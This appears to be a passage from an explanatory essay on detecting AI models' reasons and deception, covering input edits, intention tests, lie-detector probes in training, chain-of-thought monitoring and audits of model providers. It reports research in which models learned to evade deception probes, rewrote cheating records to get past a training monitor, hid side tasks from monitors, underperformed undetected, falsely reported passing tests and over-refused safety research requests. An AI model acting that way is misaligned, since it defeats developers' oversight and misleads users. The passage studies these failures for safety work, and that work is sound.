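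A developer can also combine the two approaches by changing the activations to imitate an edit to the prompt. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a module that edits activations halfway through a model so that the model responds as if the prompt had suggested that a story's author was in the wrong. Copying the activations that the changed prompt would produce may not reproduce the change in behaviour. Training the module to match the model's output probabilities worked better. Both kinds of autoencoder learn by rebuilding activations, so their training may give too little weight to the parts that affect behaviour.

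### What an edit can miss

Editing the input tests only the causes someone has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always propose an approximately correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses. They base this partly on four published cases, and in all four someone had already noticed the behaviour.

Single edits can also mislead when causes interact. Renaming either input of Gemma's function prevented most of the mistakes, because the two names caused them together. Causes are harder to detect when each is enough on its own. Suppose an agent skips its tests if either the deadline is short or the instructions discourage long replies. When both conditions hold, the agent still skips its tests after either one is removed, so a developer who makes one edit at a time could wrongly dismiss both.

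Many edits change more than one thing. A judge flagged about 10% of the edits in the study for this reason, and about 10% of the effects did not reappear when another agent carried out the same edit in its own way. Between a third and two-thirds of the experiments concerned behaviour without a clear cause, such as a story whose heroine's name changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording. An edit can also make a situation look more or less like a test, and a developer who doesn't know which details the model recognises as signs of a test cannot keep them constant.

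Testing whether an edit changes rare behaviour takes far more than 30 runs. If an agent sabotages one task in 10,000, the developer would probably see no sabotage in 30 runs either before or after the edit. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without sabotage after the edit to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen.

Most prompts in the study had at most 8,000 characters, and the answers were short. A coding agent may work for hours, and an edit at the start can lead it to request files and websites whose contents aren't in the log. The developer can instead edit the logged context from just before the suspicious step and sample only that step. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar with longer conversations, cutting them off before each of the model's turns. This approach misses causes that have already had their effect. If a misleading instruction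 sent the agent to the wrong file an hour earlier, deleting the instruction now leaves the contents of that file in the context.

### From a cause to an intention

Gemma's mistake depended on the names of two inputs, but that isn't evidence that Gemma was trying to achieve anything by it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that requires a different kind of edit to test. By this definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent as the one it took.

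In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob, setting the fire costs him 10, and he doesn't care about the car, so setting the fire gives him 90. If he were going to get the insurance anyway, he wouldn't set the fire, because doing nothing would give him 100. He therefore intended to collect the insurance. If instead the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still set the fire, because doing nothing would give him 0. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car.

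An agent can act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed even when she doesn't give, would make not giving just as good for her. That set includes all three benefits but not the newsletter the charity also sends her.

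An observer usually doesn't know what an AI system values or believes. Ward and colleagues therefore add a test that uses only behaviour. Let Γ(M) be the policy that the system adopts in situation M, and let M* be the same situation with the outcome guaranteed. The system counts as intending the outcome if

Γ(M*) ≠ Γ(M)

again using the smallest set of outcomes that produces a change. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the system always adopts the best policy for its goals, however the situation changes, and keeps to an action only while it is strictly better than the alternative.

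They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level keep running to the end even when researchers put the coin in front of them, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running. Agents trained with the coin in varied places stop heading for the end when the coin is in front of them, so they pass the test for intending to get it.

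For language models, the edit is a statement in the prompt that the outcome is already assured. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin, and it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user medical help. In a game, GPT-4 had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued when the user said "apple" instead.

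Another of their examples shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added statement did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

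The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat that stops heating when someone lights a fire passes it, because its behaviour changes once the room is sure to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that a very broad range of systems can count as having intent under the test. They consider it more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents, and acknowledge that it is unclear how well language models can be modelled this way.

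A pattern of responses to several edits can support a stronger conclusion than a single response can. Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that all tests passed, and the developer suspects it does this to get the user to accept the work. The developer could add a note saying that the user has already accepted the work and will not read the report. If the agent makes the false claim just as often, gaining acceptance is not enough to explain it, and a habit of writing such reports is more plausible. If the false claims stop, the note may simply have made the agent more careful. To check this, the developer could instead add a similar note saying that the user will decide tomorrow. This note doesn't guarantee acceptance, so if the agent was seeking acceptance, the note should leave the rate of false claims unchanged, like "apple" in the game.

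The developer could also attach the real test results to every report, so that the false claim cannot succeed. An agent seeking acceptance might then try something else, such as altering the tests, but there is no reason to expect a new method from an agent acting out of habit. It is reasonable to attribute the goal to the agent if that goal correctly predicts the results of several new edits, while the habit explanation has to be revised after each one. The evidence still covers only the situations tried, and it could be misleading if the agent recognises the edited situations as tests.

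An agent may also take a harmful action without intending harm. An agent that deletes a customer's records to free disk space would leave them alone if it already had the space, so by this definition it intends to free the space, not to lose the records. Lawyers also use a broader concept, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A developer would want to prevent the deletion whether or not the agent intended to lose the records, but providing more storage would not stop an agent that wanted them gone.

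### The system's own account of its reasons

Karvonen and colleagues found cases in which an edit to the input contradicts the model's stated reason for acting, so asking the model or reading its chain of thought, though simpler, can mislead. They gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when it was last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. A model picking two shows at random would include any given show about four times in 30, so fame seems to have contributed little, unless being last made the model less likely to choose the show.

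A model's reasoning can also omit the cause of its answer. A user asked the same model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 answers, and in 27 its reasoning did not mention how it would portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only 3 of 30 answers described a peace-seeking leader. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson apparently overrode the request.

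To measure how often a model's stated reasons omit something that affected its answer, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether removing it changes the answer. Karvonen and colleagues used disputes in which the user gave an opinion about who was at fault, and exam questions with cues such as a professor's supposed answer. When the hint had changed the answer, they asked the model to explain its answer. Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the hint 1% of the time for the disputes and 9% for the exam questions. For a much larger Qwen model, the figures were 0% and 38%.

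Training on the results of earlier investigations improved the larger model's explanations, but not reliably. After training, the model cited the hint in 61% of the disputes and 70% of the exam questions where the hint had mattered, but also in about 30% of those where it had not. The small model learned to cite the user's opinion almost regardless of whether it mattered, in 84% of the disputes where it did and 82% of those where it did not. When other models used the explanations produced after training to predict the effects of edits, weak predictors improved and strong ones got worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

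The models did better when asked a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B answered yes for 82% of the influential opinions and 9% of the others. But this skill need not come from inside knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on the same data to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself.

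*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the opposite for a narrower task. Researchers changed some of a model's activations while it completed factual sentences, for instance by replacing those for Paris with those for Rome, and trained models to predict whether the answer would change. Qwen3-8B predicted changes in its own answers better than the other models did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the behaviour is more varied. Even if a model has some inside knowledge of its reasons, it still makes errors after training, so a developer should treat its explanation as a suggestion for the next edit to try.

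## What happens when the readings are used to train or reject the system

Suppose a probe, the log and several edits to the input all suggest that a coding agent falsely reports passing tests to get its work accepted. The developer can find out why training rewarded false reports and fix the cause, as Cursor did with Composer's rewards. It can instead reject the model and not release it, or add the probe to the training so that the model loses reward whenever the probe flags a report.

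Using the probe in training changes which lies the model tells, so a probe that catches 95% of lies before training may catch far fewer afterwards. Holmström's informativeness principle, that any signal which adds information about the agent's action is worth using, seems to support using the probe in training. But the principle assumes that the signal's error rates are fixed, like those of the alarm in the wage example.

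### When an informative signal is worth nothing

A signal can be informative and still useless, even if nobody can tamper with it. In *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) describe a manager who can invest in a project the firm understands, shirk, or invest in a far-fetched project out of personal interest. Hours in the office help show whether the manager is shirking. But if the manager is tempted by the far-fetched project instead, he will be in the office whichever project he chooses, so paying for hours gains nothing. Holmström's condition doesn't account for this case because it compares the desired action only with slightly different ones. Similarly, an alarm for skipped tests doesn't help if the agent is tempted to edit the tests instead.

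A signal that helps detect every possible deviation can still have no value if the agent has several equally strong temptations, because changing the pay to weaken one may strengthen another by the same amount. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that this happens only by coincidence, so almost any small change in the numbers restores the signal's value.

In the standard model, an extra signal can never make the principal worse off, because a principal who sees both the outcome x and the signal y can still use the best pay schedule based on x alone. Likewise, an AI developer who takes a reading but ignores it when setting rewards is no worse off. A developer who puts the reading into the reward may choose a rule that is worse than ignoring the probe, unless they know every way the model might lie and how often the probe would catch each one.

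A more precise measure can also weaken incentives. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau and Edmans, 2013) studies contracts that pay only when performance beats a target. Suppose the target is 100, and measured performance averages 90 with effort and 70 without. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20, effort raises the chance of beating the target from 7% to 31%. If the standard deviation falls to 5, effort raises it only from almost zero to 2%. The agent then has little reason to work unless the principal lowers the target.

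### Measures that the agent can change

*Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates* (Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, 2021) models an agent who chooses the joint distribution of all the signals, and so can adjust each measure separately as well as the outcome. Under the best contract, pay depends on the sum of estimates of the things the principal values, weighted as the principal weights them. A measure is then useful only if it helps to estimate what the principal values, and being sensitive to effort is no longer enough. If the contract can include that outcome directly, other measures add nothing.

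A model in training resembles this agent, because training can change any feature of its output that affects the reward. For a developer who wants working code, rewarding code that passes tests run by other software is therefore better than rewarding a low score from a lie detector. But much of what developers want, including honesty about things that nobody can check, has no equally direct measure.

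Frankel and Kartik (2019) study how a measure becomes less informative as the stakes rise. In a simplified version of their model, a test score equals ability plus s times a person's tendency to game tests, where s is the size of the stakes. If ability and this tendency vary equally and independently, the share of the variation in scores that reflects ability is 1/(1 + s²). That share is 100% when nothing depends on the score, 50% when s is 1, and 10% when s is 3. A principal who can commit to giving the score less weight gets a more informative score.

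A principal may also have reasons not to look at all. Crémer (1995) considers an employer who could investigate why a project failed. An employer who finds that the worker is capable will want to keep them, so the worker has less to fear from failure. An employer who sees only the failure can threaten dismissal more credibly. The informed employer has the same commitment problem as the principal who announced a pass mark and was then tempted to overlook a poor score.

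Prat (2005) considers an adviser who wants to appear able. If the principal watches what the adviser does, the adviser may do what able advisers usually do, even when the adviser's private information favours something else. The principal can avoid this by watching only the results. Grading a model's chain of thought could create a similar problem, by rewarding reasoning that looks conventional even if it did not produce the answer.

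### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when a lie detector influences training. The paper introduces a set of 65,000 examples, each with a question, background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer says that nothing has and mentions a rise in usage.

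The training has four steps:

1. The researchers train a simple probe on a small share of the examples, whose answers they have labelled as truthful or deceptive.
2. The probe checks the answers in the other examples. A careful evaluator judges those it flags, and a cheap evaluator, who usually prefers a convincing lie, judges the rest.
3. A reward model learns to predict the evaluators' preferences.
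4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The evaluators are simulated. A lie that the probe misses is worth 2, the truth 1, and a lie that the probe catches −1. If the probe catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, which is less than the truth is worth when t is above one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the probe would catch would therefore do best to be honest, even with a fairly poor probe. But a model that learns which lies get past the probe gains by telling those.

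Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie-detecting probe can produce either honest models or models that lie undetected. With a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out its own answers, some models evaded the probe and deceived more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the probe was more accurate or the penalty for moving away from the original model was stronger. Another method, which learns only from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of probe accuracy. A model trained that way has fewer opportunities to discover new lies that the probe misses.

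In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. With a probe that caught 99% of the lies in the original examples, 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers after training were undetected lies, compared with 14% of the largest model's. The researchers counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 99.9%, so these figures may include lies that the lower threshold used in training would have caught.

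Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute much of the improvement with size to larger models being more honest to begin with. Before this training, the smallest models deceived in about 80% of their answers and the largest in under 20%. The improvement doesn't mean that large models are worse at finding a probe's weaknesses. When the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, the larger Llama and Qwen reward models were better than the smaller ones at picking out undetected lies and scoring them above honest answers.

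With weaker probes, deception was common. In one version of the experiment, the probe detected 60% of the lies in the training data, well above the one-third threshold, but the 70-billion-parameter model still deceived on 78% of test questions. This suggests the model had learned to tell the kind of lies the probe misses.

The probe read the activations of the original model as it processed the new model's answers, so the new model could evade it only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a smaller model's answers changed to mention "operational constraints" when it was asked about an algorithm that favoured wealthy people, and to leave out that a prized vase was probably counterfeit when it was asked whether a museum was ready for a gala. When the researchers trained a new probe on the new model's own activations, the rate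 of undetected deception was about the same.

### How strongly training favours the lies a probe misses

The penalty for moving away from the original model is called KL regularization. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. If training reaches the best possible result, each answer's new probability is proportional to

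old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a model lies in 30% of its answers before training. A probe that catches 99% of lies misses 0.3% of all answers, and one that catches 90% misses 3%. With the rewards above, the formula gives these shares after training:

| Strength of the penalty, β | Undetected lies if the probe caught 99% | Undetected lies if the probe caught 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
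| 0.5 | 3% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99% | Over 99% |

An undetected lie is worth 1 more than the truth, so training multiplies its odds relative to the truth by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 0.2. Lies caught by the probe almost disappear in every case where β is 0.5 or less. A developer who looked only at the number of flags would think the training had worked.

Real training stops well short of this limit. Cundy and Gleave usually set β to 0.1, and accurate probes still produced mostly honest models. One likely reason is that an accurate probe leaves few undetected lies in the training data, so the reward model has few examples that teach it to reward such lies. The calculation suggests that longer or less restricted training could undo this advantage.

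### Lies that nobody requested

The probe's accuracy also depends on how researchers obtain the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two Llama models write deceptive answers, usually by instructing them to deceive. A language model judged some answers to be deceptive even though the Llama models had not been told to deceive. The probe detected the requested lies very well but flagged only 9% of the unrequested lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter model. When the researchers paired each unrequested lie with a truthful answer to the same question, the off-policy probe, trained on other models' answers, scored the lie higher only 54% and 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

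Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the unrequested lies are subtle. Many mislead by omission or euphemism, and some reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer. In one pair, both answers tell a religious leader that explosives disguised as religious objects passed through a checkpoint. The probe scored both at 0.09, and a reader might well judge them equally honest too.

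Some of these labels are therefore doubtful, but the result still matters for training. At catch rates of 9% and 2%, both far below one third, a lie is worth 1.73 and 1.94 on average, compared with 1 for the truth. Omission and euphemism are also how the trained models got past the probe. A developer who tests a probe on requested lies could believe it catches 99% of deception when it misses most of the kind that training will favour.

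A probe can also fail by flagging too much. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one on a different set of lies from those in the experiment and set it to catch 99% of the experiment's lies. It then flagged about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Such a probe saves a careful evaluator little work. A version of the method that penalizes every flagged answer without review also penalizes these truthful answers during training. Undetected deception was no higher as a result, though the researchers don't know why.

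### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

Penalizing a model for what a monitor sees in its chain of thought can teach the model to stop showing it without making the model behave better. OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning, from reading the chain of thought. Some graders have read it by accident, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of those cases. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor.

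Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a similar mistake. The company says it does not train against monitors that read the chain of thought or activations, but names two exceptions. It filtered some training examples from earlier models using their chains of thought. A technical error also gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, mostly in computer-use and office tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how the models reason in writing, but considers it plausible that it affected their ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing anything down.

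That ability has grown somewhat. In tests where Mythos Preview had to complete a secret side task while writing a long chain of thought, it did so undetected 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The increase could come from the error, greater general ability, or both.

OpenAI has reported a larger change in how well its models control their chains of thought. OpenAI's earlier article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, treated this limitation as reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra stated that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Forkast, the measured rate of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without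 detection and sometimes carry out sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning encoded in ordinary text, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. If those flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the difference could be because Astra reveals less of its reasoning there.

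None of this establishes that training pressure made Astra harder to monitor, and its design may also contribute. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing a word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) quotes experts who worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. A rule against grading the chain of thought would not prevent this outcome.

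### Learning from a reading without training on it

Anthropic uses what its monitors find to decide what to change in training, so the readings still affect the model indirectly. To limit this effect, the company keeps three sets of material separate. Audits and monitoring reveal a problem. Researchers then build a small fixed test that reproduces it and use the test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the audits nor the test. If the model later behaves better in the audits, this is probably not because it learned the audits themselves.

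For example, when a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance in certain stylistic features between two sets of training data. Correcting the imbalance solved the problem without any training on safety research requests. Anthropic has deliberately left some other problems uncorrected, including models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, because it has not yet done enough work to identify the cause.

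This approach is slow. Anthropic says its correction for blackmail took several months. The approach also relies on the researchers' judgement about the cause, and repeatedly trying to improve results on a fixed test can fit the model to that test. But a single correction reveals much less about a detector's weaknesses than hundreds of thousands of scored answers do.

### Readings that may be safe to train on

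Some researchers have used readings as rewards with apparent success. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses probes to find claims a model has probably made up. The model then retracts or corrects each claim, and other probes score how well it did. All the probes read a fixed copy of the original model, so the model in training cannot improve its score by changing the activations they measure.

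The full system, which chose the best of 32 attempts at each intervention, reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 points of this came from the model making fewer false claims after training. Another 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves, and 35 came from leaving them in the text, where they influenced what the model wrote next. This is good evidence for using probes while a model is running, but weaker evidence that training on a probe makes the model more truthful. Made-up facts may also be an easier case than deliberate deception, since the model gains nothing by hiding them from the probe until the probe affects its reward.

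Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work on using deception probes directly in reinforcement learning. This can teach the model to evade the probe, but either a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model or a suitable weight on the probe's penalty prevented evasion. Together, the experiments suggest that training on a reading is safest when the detector catches nearly all of the relevant lies, its training examples resemble the answers it will judge, and the model cannot move far from an honest starting point. A developer can check the last condition directly, but the first is much harder to establish, because the same probe performed so differently on requested and unrequested lies.

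The developer can also reduce the incentive to evade detection. After early versions of Mythos Preview took destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training tasks that penalized such actions. These tasks gave no reward for completing the work, so the model gained nothing by taking a shortcut in a less visible way. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, by contrast, an undetected lie earns more than the truth.

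### Rejecting models until one passes

A developer who never trains on a detector may still use it to decide which model to release. If a model fails, the developer trains another and tests that one. This also favours models the detector cannot catch, but more weakly, because the developer is only choosing among models that training has already produced.

Suppose the detector flags 5% of honest models, 95% of dishonest models of a familiar kind, and no dishonest models of an unfamiliar kind. The developer trains models independently until one passes. The outcome depends on what the training process usually produces:

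| Type of model | Mostly honest process: share before and after testing | Mostly dishonest process: share before and after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80%, then 96.3% | 8%, then 53.9% |
| Dishonest, familiar kind | 18%, then 1.1% | 90%, then 31.9% |
| Dishonest, unfamiliar kind | 2%, then 2.5% | 2%, then 14.2% |
| Average number of models trained | 1.3 | 7.1 |

Testing helps in both cases, since the released model is much more likely to be honest than a model chosen at random. But testing also increases the share of undetectable models by a factor equal to the average number of models trained. This increase is negligible when the training process mostly produces honest models, but sevenfold when it mostly produces dishonest ones. A developer who has rejected six models in a row should therefore suspect the process as well as the models. Training with a β of 0.2 had a much larger effect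 in the earlier calculation, raising undetected lies from 0.3% to 39%, a factor of about 130.

The calculation assumes that each new model is independent of the detector's earlier verdicts. In practice, a developer would probably read why the last model failed and adjust the training, which makes the process more like training on the detector. Anthropic's tests of its own training monitor give some idea of the difference. Mythos Preview rewrote records of cheating to make them harder to detect. With one attempt, it never got a type of cheating below the monitor's threshold for reporting a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded for about 40% of the types tested. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor. A developer who revises a model after every rejection reveals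 some of the same information, but can limit this by reserving one detector for the final candidate.

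## Who can look, and who reads what is recorded

A developer can reserve a detector for its final candidate because it has the activations that the detector reads. A company that buys access to the finished model has no activations, and it has to take the developer's word that anyone ran the detector at all. The same action can therefore be in plain view for one party and hidden from another. For a model whose weights are not public, access usually looks like this:

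| | Weights | Activations | Full chain of thought | Logs | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for events on other companies' computers | Yes |
| Business customer | No | No | Usually a summary | Its own requests and tools | Can repeat a request, but cannot be sure the same model answers |
| End user | No | No | A summary or nothing | The answer, sometimes with a list of steps | Can ask again |
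| Outside auditor | Only by agreement or law | Only by agreement or law | Only by agreement or law | For the systems and dates agreed | Through the public service, or more by agreement |
| Regulator | If the law provides for it | If the law provides for it | If the law provides for it | On request, where the law allows | If the law provides for it |
| Supervising AI agent | No | No | Usually not | What other agents report, plus any logs its builder passes on | Can give the subtask to another copy |

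According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), end users and outside auditors usually see a fixed interface and control neither how the service samples its answers nor what it logs. An AI agent that supervises other agents can see little more. It may run on the same weights as they do, but Rauba and colleagues point out that whatever a subordinate agent has read stays in that agent's own context.

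When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can study their own copy as closely as the developer can. But many customers pay another company to run the model, and downloading the weights doesn't show them what that company is running.

### Providers that run a different model

A company that runs a model for customers fits Holmström's theory better than the model does. The company is known to want money, and its customers can't see what it does. It can bill them for a large model and run a cheaper one. Because a model's answers vary anyway, one poor answer doesn't prove that the company switched models.

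*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not sell it. The researchers identified 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, then tested eight models at each of three services. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers note that their identity test is probabilistic and does not establish what the sellers intended. The tests also covered only three resellers, so they do not show how often large cloud companies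 substitute models.

A customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a different model has few good ways to test for it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed version of the same model, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name doesn't reveal its size or whether the provider has compressed it. A provider could also recognise an auditor's standard questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.

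An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the provider's text. The auditor feeds each answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how surprising the copy finds it. The surprise of a token is −log of the probability that the copy gave it, so unlikely tokens count for more. Each answer's score is

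z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If an answer has an expected surprise of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and an actual surprise of 135, its score is 3.5.

Honest providers also change the text, for example by choosing a different temperature or adding their own instructions. These choices tend to shift all the answers' scores together, whereas a provider that substitutes another model for some requests produces a few answers that stand out. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance out to about zero and counts the answers that still score above 3. It accuses the provider only if this count is higher than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

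With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in total, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it almost never detected the substitute, which was the previous version of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The test caught that version 69% of the time when another company served it, so detection depends on how a provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is.

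*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests an audit for services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The audit flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slight change of temperature only 8% of the time. It also flagged 61% of cases in which only the model's reasoning effort had changed. The paper counts such a change as honest. But a provider that secretly reduces reasoning effort is shirking in almost the literal sense, so a customer who paid for careful reasoning might disagree.

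Even a reliable test gives the customer only statistical evidence, which a court might not accept. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can certify what software they ran. These would let the customer verify which model was used, but only if the provider agrees to use them.

### Providers that overstate the bill

Most providers charge by the token, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider could report four and double the charge for the word, although the user receives the same text. The researchers describe this as moral hazard, citing Holmström, but note that the provider, who is the agent, sets the price here, whereas in the standard theory the principal designs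 the contract.

One remedy would be to make providers disclose the probabilities from which the model drew its tokens, so that an implausible division of the text into tokens would stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the plausible division with the most tokens is computationally hard. But they also wrote a faster method that finds one with enough extra tokens to raise the bill by more than the method costs to run, so disclosure alone doesn't remove the incentive to overcharge.

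Charging by the character removes the provider's incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, if a bill is the sum of a price for each token, this incentive disappears only when each token's price is proportional to its number of characters. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it, so the choice of tokens is still hidden but no longer affects the payment.

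The user can't count the characters of reasoning that the provider bills for but doesn't show. Someone with more access would have to do so, and the same research group has designed a related audit for the tokens in visible answers. In Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, the auditor has the model's token probabilities and starts with a score of 1. For each answer, it estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts this from the number the provider reported. If the difference is E, the score becomes

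new score = old score × (1 + λE)

where λ is a small positive weight. When the provider is honest, E averages zero and the expected score stays at 1. A score that behaves this way and cannot fall below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who waits for 20 before accusing anyone will therefore accuse an honest provider at most 5% of the time, however long the audit lasts. If every report were one token too high and λ were 0.05, the score would pass 20 after 62 answers. In the researchers' experiments, the audit caught dishonest reports within about 70.

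In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ways for a provider to overcharge without being detected under three published audits, including this one. They blame the audits' reliance on evidence that the provider controls.

### An audit that sees only a summary

Even a regulator with everything in the developer's row of the table cannot read billions of weights, so it has to work from a simpler description of the model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies which description the regulator should ask for.

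In their model, an agent such as a lender builds a complex formula for scoring people. The principal, such as a financial regulator, cannot understand the whole formula and sees only a summary, a linear regression of the score on a few variables. The principal can require this summary to take a particular form. The agent complies but designs the rest of the formula to suit itself.

An obvious choice is the summary that explains as much of the formula as possible. Blattner and colleagues prove that the principal generally does better with a different one. Let f_A be the formula the agent wants and f_P the one the principal wants. The principal should choose the variables x that minimize the average of

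(f_A − f_P − βx)²

with β set to fit as well as it can. In other words, the summary should explain the disagreement between the two parties, even if it explains little of the formula itself.

Their examples include a company that delegates the screening of job applicants to a manager. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager wants to add 10 points for a degree and subtract 10 for a gap in the résumé. The company wants to subtract only 6 for a gap, because gaps are more common among women. Half the applicants have a degree and, independently, 30% have a gap. The company can fix the average score and inspect one variable.

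| What the company does | Points for a degree | Points for a gap | Average squared distance from the score it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects the use of degrees | +10 | −10 | 3.36 |
| Inspects the use of gaps | +10 | −6 | 0 |
| Allows scores based only on degrees | +10 | None | 7.56 |

A general-purpose audit would look at degrees, because they account for more of the variation in scores. But the company and the manager already agree about degrees, so the audit would change nothing. The last row is the policy of allowing only formulas simple enough to understand completely. Blattner and colleagues show that this policy is worthwhile only if the disagreement is harder to summarize than the formula the principal wants.

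They tested the idea on about 300,000 credit records with over 500 variables. A lender free to choose its formula would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants outside ethnic or racial minorities than applicants from them. A general-purpose audit reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and an audit aimed at differences between the groups reduced it almost to zero. Restricting the lender to a simple formula narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

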